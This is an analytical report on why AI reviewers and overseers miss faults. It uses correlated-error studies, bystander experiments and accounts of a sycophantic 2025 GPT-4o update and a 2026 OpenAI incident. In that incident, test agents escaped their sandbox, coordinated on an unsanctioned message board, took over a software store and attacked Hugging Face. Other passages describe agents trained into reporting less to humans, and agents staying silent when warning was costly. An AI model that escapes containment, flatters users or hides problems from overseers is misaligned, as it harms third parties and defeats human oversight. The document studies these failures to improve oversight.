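Ghanem and Al-Bander take a realistic correlation from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two votes. The judges were models from seven families, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Kohli gave them 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct.

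The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%, so adding the other eight judges barely improved accuracy.

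Kohli tried the obvious remedies. Rewording the prompt made no real difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Cutting the panel to one judge per family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, and the next two pairs also combined judges from different companies. Human panels were roughly twice as independent, although that figure is estimated from pooled answers.

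It is uncertain how much of this applies to safety reviews. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and a judge that disagrees with the majority of a hundred people on such a pair is not necessarily wrong. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli also warns that the correlation may be higher or lower in open-ended work such as code review, which is closer to what Heron's reviewers do.

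Ghanem and Al-Bander use the panel to estimate a floor on the share of faults missed. If some faults are invisible to every reviewer built on the same parts, adding more such reviewers reduces the other misses towards zero but still leaves those faults undetected. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the effective number for nine of them is two, the floor could be as high as 4.6%. Adding one reviewer built on different parts might then help more than adding any number of similar ones.

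The floor could also be much lower, or zero. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this correction to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. A model in which faults simply range from easy to hard can match the same figures for one and two reviewers, but under it all nine reviewers would miss 0.94% of faults instead of 4.64%. Finding out which model is right requires testing groups of at least three reviewers, because both models fit the data on pairs.

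The paper's most quotable figure needs even more care because it is based on assumptions rather than measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate that an ordinary internal audit would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. In such an audit, a company's audit team uses a second AI agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have a common cause, which means it catches 9.9% of what the first agent missed, and that the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches. Multiplying 9.9% by 60% gives 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0% to 15.7%, and they warn against quoting these figures as expected detection rates for any real system.

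### Do different models make different mistakes?

Evidence of similar errors extends well beyond one panel. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even after accounting for which company made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

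Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. Each grader tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer that shares Heron's blind spot would miss Heron's fault for the same reason.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models' answers agree than their accuracy alone would explain. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a version of the test with known answers (51% against 41%).

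These models are old now, but newer studies find the same pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. It found an average error correlation of 0.36 and an effective number of about 2.6. Here the model family did matter, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three models with that correlation count as about 1.2, though the paper gives 1.3. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at models from 20 providers and concluded that there was little diversity to exploit.

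*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a panel of models can outvote a correct answer. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on most of the questions the panel got wrong, it had outvoted a model that was right. For Heron, this is a reason to investigate a lone objection instead of counting votes, although a developer that stopped for every lone objection would also stop for many false ones.

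Agreement among AI reviewers can also be worthless when they report a fault. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a claim that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been ordered to find holes in the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

A different kind of check may therefore help more than a different model. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), researchers planted 553 faults in the recorded evidence behind research claims. A program that applied fixed rules found all of them, while two AI judges given the same evidence found 61.8% and 57.7%. Such a program finds only the faults its rules cover, though, and nobody may have thought to write a rule about deleted backups. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of AI reviewers for hardware code, recommends combining different models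 or settling disagreements by simulation rather than asking the same model again.

### Estimating what nobody found

If two reviewers keep separate lists of faults, the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many faults both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The method came to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

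Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in Heron, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found. If it also found about half of all the faults, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so both reviewers missed about 5.

This method assumes that the second reviewer was as likely to find a fault on the first list as any other fault. If both reviewers find the easy ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The more alike the reviewers are, the fewer remaining faults the method predicts. If Heron has 100 faults, the earlier reviewers, who rarely miss an easy fault and usually miss a hard one, find an average of 90 each, with about 87 in common. The method then puts the total at 93.4. Together they have found 93.2, so it looks as if nothing is left, but almost seven faults remain and nearly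 all of them are hard.

The method has a mixed record in practice. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. Estimates can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that when ecologists identify animals by their DNA, laboratory errors create "ghost" animals that are never caught again, which raises the estimate. A false alarm from only one AI reviewer would do the same. If an AI auditor has read another's report and repeats its conclusions, the overlap between their findings is useless for the estimate.

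Even so, a low estimate is useful as a minimum. If comparing the lists gives an estimate of five remaining faults, there are probably at least five, unless false alarms or a deliberate division of the work kept the overlap small. Only someone who sees both lists can make the estimate, and when non-disclosure agreements keep the reviewers apart, that is usually the developer. A developer that could have made this comparison but launched without it has less excuse than the reviewers, who each saw only one list.

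### Blame for a fault that everyone missed

In the example with easy and hard faults, a fault that five reviewers all miss is almost certainly a hard one. So if each reviewer actually did the work, the fact that everyone missed Heron's habit of deleting backups is some evidence in each reviewer's favour. It is unfair to blame a reviewer for missing something that any competent reviewer with the same access and time would probably have missed.

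But *t* only measures how often reviewers miss a fault, which might be because the fault is subtle or because reviewers in the field are habitually careless. Four of Knight and Leveson's students compared cosines, and the other 23 did not. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a lack of understanding of numerical analysis. The fact that four students made it doesn't mean that any competent person would have. For an AI system, one could give the faulty version to new reviewers who don't know what went wrong and see how many find the fault. If nearly all of them do, the original five should have to explain why they missed it.

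In the earlier example, two reviewers from one pool both missed 6.8% of the faults and two from different pools both missed 0.36%, although every reviewer was equally good. The reviewers can't be blamed for that difference, but whoever picked them might be. The choice of reviewers can also affect verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges favour their own model family, and that changing a panel's members changed the outcome in 18.5% of comparisons between two answers.

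A developer that has Heron graded by five copies of one model, and then advertises five independent checks, would find it hard to plead ignorance in late 2026, since Thompson does not excuse negligent ignorance. A developer that hired reviewers with models from five different companies is in a better position because it did what many people would have advised, though Kohli's results suggest that it may have gained little. It could still be at fault if an easy check of another kind was available, such as a script that counts the customer's backup files before and after each test.

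Sometimes reviewers rely on the same model without anyone having planned it. The evaluator, the volunteers and a regulator might each pick the most popular model for their own tools, unaware that the others had done the same. This resembles the responsibility voids of Braham and van Hees, since each decision is reasonable and no one is responsible for the combination. The simplest remedy is for every reviewer to disclose which models it relied on. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol gives an auditor no more than 1 out of 3 for substrate if either side keeps this secret, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". If an evaluator refuses to disclose its tools, the developer can't know whether that evaluator's clean report adds anything to the other four, however carefully it tested Heron.

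## What happens when a duty to speak up is shared: experiments on people and AI agents

Suppose three reviewers have each noticed Heron deleting backups. It no longer matters how alike their blind spots are, because any of them could warn the developer. But each can leave the warning to the other two. Psychologists have tested how people behave in this position since the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun similar tests on AI agents.

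### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese from their apartments and that none had called the police. Commentators blamed the apathy of city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that each witness had held back partly because others were watching too.

The researchers seated students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each session had only one real subject, and the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the subject couldn't find out what anyone else was doing. They timed how long the subject took to leave the room and tell an assistant at the end of the corridor.

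Of the subjects who believed that only they could hear the seizure, 85% reported it before the victim's voice cut off, about two minutes after he began to speak. The figure fell to 62% among those who believed one other person could hear it, and to 31% among those who believed four others could. This is the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help when others could help instead.

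The victim needs only one bystander to report. If each of *n* bystanders reports with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| People who could hear the seizure | Chance that any given one reports it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

By the time the voice cut off, the extra bystanders had not improved the victim's chance of getting help, and earlier in the seizure they had reduced it. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone had helped was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five. The near-perfect match in the last column is partly luck, since only 13 subjects heard the seizure in the largest group, and one more report from them would have raised 84% to 91%.

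Darley and Latané suggested three reasons for the effect. The pressure to help and the blame for not helping are both spread across everyone present, and each person can assume that somebody else has already acted. Reviewers separated by non-disclosure agreements are in much the same position as students in separate rooms, and have as little evidence that anyone else has sent a warning.

The subjects who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these subjects were still undecided when time ran out. This complicates Björnsson's account, on which people share the blame for a harm that happens because they cared too little, since someone may care a good deal and still fail to act for fear of looking foolish. Subjects in the larger groups also said that the presence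 of others had made no difference to them, so a reviewer's sincere assurance that the other reviewers did not influence its silence is weak evidence.

### Street fights on camera

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues note in *Would I be Helped?* (2019) that the newspaper story behind the experiment was doubtful. They studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of the conflicts, at least one bystander stepped in to calm the situation or help a victim. The odds of this rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

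On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most people did nothing even though victims usually got help. The footage shows that in a large enough crowd, the number of possible helpers can more than make up for each one's reluctance, so it doesn't refute the bystander effect.

People in a street can see the fight and one another, so they can tell whether anyone has stepped in, and joining someone who has is easier than going first. Some may have been friends of the people fighting, because Philpot and colleagues counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander. Heron's reviewers have few of these advantages unless they share a message channel, and a deleted backup is much harder to notice than a punch.

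### The volunteer's dilemma

A group can fail to act even if everyone in it understands the situation and reasons well. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which each of *n* people can give up an amount *c* to produce a benefit *b* for everybody, where *b* is larger than *c*. One volunteer is enough, so any others give up *c* without adding to the benefit. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets the benefit.

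Suppose the players cannot communicate and each stays silent with the same probability, *q*. Someone who speaks up always gets *b* − *c*. Someone who stays silent gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 players are silent too, which is worth *b* × (1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. If speaking up paid more, everyone would do it, and if silence paid more, nobody would. The players therefore settle where the two are equal:

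*b* − *c* = *b* × (1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

The probability that all *n* stay silent is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). If a warning costs a tenth of what it is worth to each player, the results are:

| Players | Each stays silent | All stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |

As the group grows, the last column approaches 10%, the ratio of cost to benefit. Halving the cost of speaking up would cut the chance that all five players stay silent from 5.6% to 2.4%.

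Experiments with human players support only half of this. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that these experiments confirm that each person volunteers less in a larger group, but typically don't find that larger groups lose the benefit more often. The seizure experiment had a similar result by the time the voice cut off. So it would be wrong to tell a developer that adding a fifth reviewer makes it more likely that nobody speaks up, but fair to warn that the fifth may add little.

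The game also assumes that whoever gives the warning shares in the benefit. If an evaluator would lose a client by objecting and the benefit would go to Heron's customers, the evaluator might do better by staying silent even if it were the only reviewer, so cutting the number of reviewers wouldn't solve that problem.

The dilemma has other stable outcomes, in which one particular player volunteers and the rest rely on that player. Diekmann (1993) points out that a group usually cannot reach these outcomes without coordination. If everyone knows that the evaluator is the one who reports deleted files, the evaluator has a reason to report them and nobody else needs to. Thompson's proposal to name overseers in advance would provide this coordination.

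### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued that extra guards might make the facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists the three ways this could happen: "common mode error", "social shirking" and "overcompensation".

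A common-mode error is another name for a common-cause failure. Every new guard adds an insider who might help an attacker, and a single traitor may be able to disable the rest. Social shirking is the bystander effect among guards, each of whom relies on the others to stay alert. Overcompensation happens when people take bigger risks because they feel better protected. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three problems, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that an argument is internally consistent, but not how often real guards shirk.

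All three could apply to Heron. Each outside evaluator that receives a version without safeguards is another place it could leak from. A reviewer may test less because four others are testing. And a developer with five reviewers may launch earlier, cancelling out the safety that the fifth one added. If so, the developer is at fault for that decision, even if all five reviewers did what they promised.

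### Six agents and one faulty order

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested whether sharing a duty to report makes AI agents less vigilant. Six agents handled an order in turn, from certifying the raw materials, through manufacture, inspection and freight, to receiving the goods at a shop. Each completed its step and filed a report in which it could raise an alarm. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. No agent could read another's report, so, like Darley and Latané's students, none knew whether anyone else had raised an alarm.

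Arslan varied whether one, three or six companies ran the six steps, and whether the agents' instructions made flagging anomalies an individual duty that nobody could delegate or a collective duty that all of them shared. As a control, other agents received similar individual or collective language about documentation instead. Arslan also ran every order without a defect, to check whether agents raised alarms when nothing was wrong. The experiment used 345,600 requests to each of two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

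Before collecting the data, Arslan registered a prediction that a shared duty would reduce reporting by more as the number of companies in the chain grew. The paper calls this "chain length", although every chain had six steps. The prediction failed. The estimated effect, measured against the documentation control, was +1.1 percentage points for the GPT model and −1.3 for the Claude model, and neither differed reliably from zero.

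In an exploratory analysis, Arslan did find a difference between the two kinds of duty. He subtracted the alarm rate on clean orders from the alarm rate on faulty ones. Agents with an individual duty scored higher on this measure than agents with a shared one, by 3.8 points for GPT and 5.9 for Claude. The gap was about the same whether one, three or six companies were involved, whereas a bystander effect should grow with the number of parties. With the instructions about documentation, agents with an individual duty scored lower, by 4.6 and 4.7 points.

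The effect on the GPT model also depended on the wording. The individual duty gave it an advantage of 9.3 points in the most emphatic of three versions, but only 0.8 and 1.4 points in the other two, too small to distinguish from zero. The Claude model improved with all three. This is modest evidence that firmly telling an agent that reporting is its own job can help, and no evidence that agents report less as more companies join.

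The test could have missed a bystander effect. Arslan's main measure was whether at least one of the six agents raised an alarm, so the result would be the same whether one agent spoke up or all six did. The agents also lost nothing by speaking up, unlike volunteers in the volunteer's dilemma. Both models were small. Arslan tried seven other cheap models, and three of them never raised an alarm in 300 attempts.

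### An auditor that repeats what it reads

Arslan then gave a further AI model the job of working out where each defect had entered. This auditor read either the six agents' reports or the raw records of the order. An agent that raised an alarm also stated in its report which step it suspected, and Arslan tested what happened after deleting that one statement and leaving everything else. The results for orders that the GPT agents handled were:

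| What the auditor read | Correct when no agent had named the true origin | Correct when an agent had named it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the suspected step | 4.1% | 70.5% |
| The same reports without it | 45.2% | 55.7% |
| Raw records | 60.3% | 76.7% |

Guessing among the five possible steps would have scored 20% in the first column. The auditor scored 4.1% because it nearly always chose a step that an agent had suggested. It could have done much better with the observations in the reports, as the second row shows, but the suggestions stopped it from using them.

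Deleting the suggestions lowered accuracy by nearly 15 points when an agent had been right. A developer deciding whether to hide suggestions therefore needs to know how often they are wrong. With these figures, hiding them improves overall accuracy if they are wrong in more than about 26% of cases. The GPT agents were wrong in 59.5% of cases, so hiding their suggestions was clearly worthwhile. The Claude agents were wrong in 27%, close to their own break-even point, and the auditor's overall accuracy barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

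Arslan found that the wrong suggestion also made stronger auditors less accurate. In the GPT agents' cases, GPT-5 found the true origin 5.0% of the time with the wrong suggestion and 28.1% without it. Claude Sonnet 5 found it 13.5% of the time with the suggestion and 52.5% without it. In a second setting, a chain of software vendors, deleting a wrong suggestion raised accuracy from 6.8% to 54.5%, while deleting a correct one made no reliable difference. Both settings were artificial, and Arslan added the deletion test after the original plan, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

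The auditor also passed on false alarms. In 7,996 attempts where no agent had objected to a clean order, it never claimed to find a defect. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT agents' cases and 62.6% of the Claude agents'. If an evaluator's report on Heron names the wrong cause and an AI auditor repeats it, the developer may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Whoever decides which documents the auditor receives then shares the blame for the error. An easy remedy is to have the auditor reach its own conclusion from the raw records before it reads anyone else's.

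Reliance can also make a reviewer do less work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts for wrong figures and could look up as many as it liked. Nine lookups were enough to cover every line. When the experimenters said that 3% of the drafts were faulty, although the true rate was 30%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and its extra misses came from the lines it skipped. A later reviewer of Heron that hears the earlier ones found almost nothing might skip lines for the same reason, and could fairly blame whoever gave it that false assurance.

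### Do AI agents behave like bystanders?

Simply repeating the classic seizure experiment with language models is risky because their training data probably describes it, and a model that recognises the story may just reproduce the textbook result. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) put simulated people through the experiment and reproduced the effect of group size. But *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tested other classic effects, found that some appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

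Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave models a less familiar task, which was to trace an identification number through logs that also contained a wrong answer. They told some models that other AI models would check their work. Announcing one auditor changed accuracy by at most four points in eight of nine comparisons. Accuracy fell sharply when the prompt claimed that two or more auditors had already agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 fell from 100% to 23% on one set of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the wrong answer. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like conformity than a bystander effect. The study didn't test models with several auditors who had expressed no opinion, which would have distinguished the two.

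Expecting an auditor didn't discourage agents from reporting another agent's cheating either. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents worked alongside one that cheated. Of those told to expect an auditor, 31.0% mentioned the cheating in their final report, compared with 29.0% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered far more, with Claude models reporting the cheating in at least 86.7% of cases and other models in at most 20%.

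AI agents can stay silent about a danger when warning others would leave them worse off, as the volunteer's dilemma would predict. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, let agents give up a reward to discover a danger in another agent's task and warn about it. GPT-5.6 Sol always did so when it would still come out slightly ahead, and never when it would end up slightly worse off. Claude Fable 5 did so in 97.9% of the decisions where it stood to lose, but in a freer version of the game it mostly stopped once discovering the danger required a modest sacrifice. Only one agent could discover each danger, so the experiment tests whether agents will make a sacrifice to warn others, not how sharing the duty affects them.

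Training may also make agents less likely to report to outsiders. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work as a company and rewarded them only for the group's results. The agents still refused to take part in harmful acts. But in two of three test scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, they became less likely to tell humans what was happening, and their reporting rate did not recover. Zarov and colleagues suspect the cause was the lack of a reward for reporting, though they did not test this. An agent that passes a test for refusing to join in wrongdoing can therefore still be a poor reviewer of its colleagues.

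### Putting one agent in charge of safety

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI teams let responsibility lapse. The researchers asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either one agent did all the work or a manager divided it among eight programmers.

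With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which might have made it more likely to find fault with the bad runs, although it had to support each label with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained much less.

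Part of this is a coverage gap rather than a bystander effect. The manager gave each programmer one piece of the program, so a programmer who never tested the whole had done what the manager asked. Adding reviewers for each piece didn't reliably help, even when instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Sharing out responsibility is also a poor explanation for the agents that saw patients being missed and could have acted, but left the problem alone because it lay outside their task.

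Srinivasan and colleagues tried three ways of assigning the missing duty. In one, they told all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In another, they required the programmers to refer any safety concern to the manager. Neither reliably solved the problem. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program, worked better, though results varied across models. Combining this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked most reliably. The lead received both the duty and the power to make changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

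For Heron, the equivalent would be a reviewer who must test the whole system and can delay the launch until somebody fixes the problems it finds. An evaluator with the same duty but no power to delay the launch could still only write a report. Naming a lead reviewer also gives the others a new reason to keep quiet, since each can assume the lead already knows. The developer would have to tell them to report whatever they find to the lead anyway.

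## Two failures inside OpenAI: the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025 and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026

Nearly everyone who could have caught the next two failures in time worked for OpenAI. Unlike Heron's reviewers, they had a common superior with the power to make them share what they knew and to stop the work. In both cases someone noticed something was wrong, and the company went ahead anyway.

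### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks.

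Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly measured whether a malicious user could get harmful help from the model, though they also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The small number of ordinary users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's experts also talked to it, in what the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

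None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but it had not made their work part of the release process. This omission is hard to excuse, because the company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

The user trial had a different problem, which was that it shared a weakness with the model's training. One change in the update rewarded the model during training for getting a thumbs up from users, and OpenAI thinks this probably made it more sycophantic, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The trial then judged the model partly by its thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on such a test, so it would be a mistake to count the training and the trial as two separate reasons for confidence.

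OpenAI had to choose between good test results and a few experts' unease, and it launched the update because users had liked it. The experts had a duty to report what they noticed, and they did, but they had no power to stop the launch. Whoever approved it knew about their doubts and could have stopped it. Giving little weight to a vague impression was understandable, but the people who decided are easier to fault for having no test that could have confirmed or dispelled it.

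OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is people's impressions and the user trials look good. It didn't say how uneasy the experts would have to be to block a launch, or who would decide.

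### A hacking test that reached the internet

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began testing a research model that it did not intend to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It had trained the model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. One test, ExploitGym, uses 898 tasks to measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off some of its public products' safeguards so that it could measure the model's full ability.

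In July, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart got onto the internet, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Most ran on the research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use. Most of this timeline comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
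|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared software store | They took the store offline, fixed the flaw, and told the store's developer |
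| 7 July | The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
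| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, and four days later it stopped all use of the research model.

### From the first sighting to the restart

The team that saw the message board in May had the first real chance to prevent the attack. It isn't clear whether the team had a duty to report what it saw, or to whom. OpenAI started writing rules on which agent behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, only after the attack. The team may have reported the problem to someone who did nothing. Blaming the team without knowing this would be unfair, but somebody at OpenAI was responsible for making sure a reporting rule existed.

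The delay probably made the agents more dangerous. The research agents that set up the new message board in July had been in training while the earlier board was open. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model, it found that more serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during training. In some cases the training had rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. If someone had stopped this in May, the July tests might have involved less experienced agents.

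On 27 June the responders knew more than the team in May had known. They had received an alert, traced it to a particular test, and found the message board. The on-call staff could at least have recommended stopping. Each agent was supposed to work alone and attack one target through one specified weakness, so anyone who knew those rules could tell that agents sharing a message board were breaking them. It is understandable that the staff didn't recommend stopping, since an agent that probes a network during a hacking test may look like it is doing its job. The responders also didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the software store on 26 June. They discovered this on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made the store crash.

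The case for blame is strongest for OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July. By then people at the company knew that agents had reached the internet, that they were communicating, and that they had taken over a piece of shared infrastructure, though perhaps no single person knew all three. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, even though responders on their own staff had found it on 27 June. Those leaders had the duty and the power to keep the tests off.

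Thompson's rule on negligent ignorance fits these leaders well. They knew that the systems under test had seized control of part of the laboratory. A competent leader would then have asked what else those systems had been doing, even without foreseeing an attack on another company. The answer was in the responders' notes from June. The leaders have a partial excuse if nobody passed those notes on, but making sure that such notes reach them is a large part of an incident-response leader's job.

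OpenAI acted on what it found on 5 July by removing the shared password that the agents had misused, blocking the weak points they had exploited and warning the software's developer, JFrog. These were sensible responses to a security hole, but they did much less about agents that would look for another one, and within about a day of the restart the agents were on the internet again. OpenAI now accepts that this kind of behaviour may not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. Security staff look for flaws in systems, while alignment researchers study why a model behaves badly. Each group could reasonably have thought that part of the problem belonged to the other, which left a coverage gap inside one company.

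It is also unclear who approved the restart. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve its return to service. If nobody's authority was clear in July, some of the blame belongs to whoever left it unclear. The company had a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff and a board committee on safety and security, both of which resembled Thompson's overseers, but neither appears in OpenAI's timeline before the attack. Perhaps nobody told them, or they took no interest in tests of a model that would never reach the public.

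Under one of the new rules, when a monitor raises a severe alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Somebody now has to justify letting a test continue, whereas in June somebody had to take the initiative to stop it. This helps with the volunteer's dilemma because a test no longer keeps running when nobody speaks up, provided that staff obey the rule. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

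### Two emails to the executives

The critic Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced the opening of a *New York Times* story of 29 September. Months before the attack, two employees had warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees told the newspaper, which had seen the messages, that the company added no security measures.

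If this account is right, those two employees are in the same position as Schmid's passenger, who asks the others for help and is refused. They saw a problem, took it to people with the power to fix it and were turned down, so it would be hard to blame them for the attack.

The executives are much more open to blame. Nobody had warned them that agents would attack Hugging Face, but the emails described the weakness that later let the attack go unnoticed for days. Unlike an on-call engineer, the executives also had the power to order better monitoring. They refused because of the release schedule. A release can be urgent, and a company that paused for every employee's worry would release very little. Still, more monitoring need not have meant stopping the tests, and it is unclear how a release date could justify haste with a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

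### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face, rather than any reviewer at OpenAI, ended the attack by cutting off the agents on 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the attack three days later, OpenAI did not yet suspect that it was itself the attacker, and it contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

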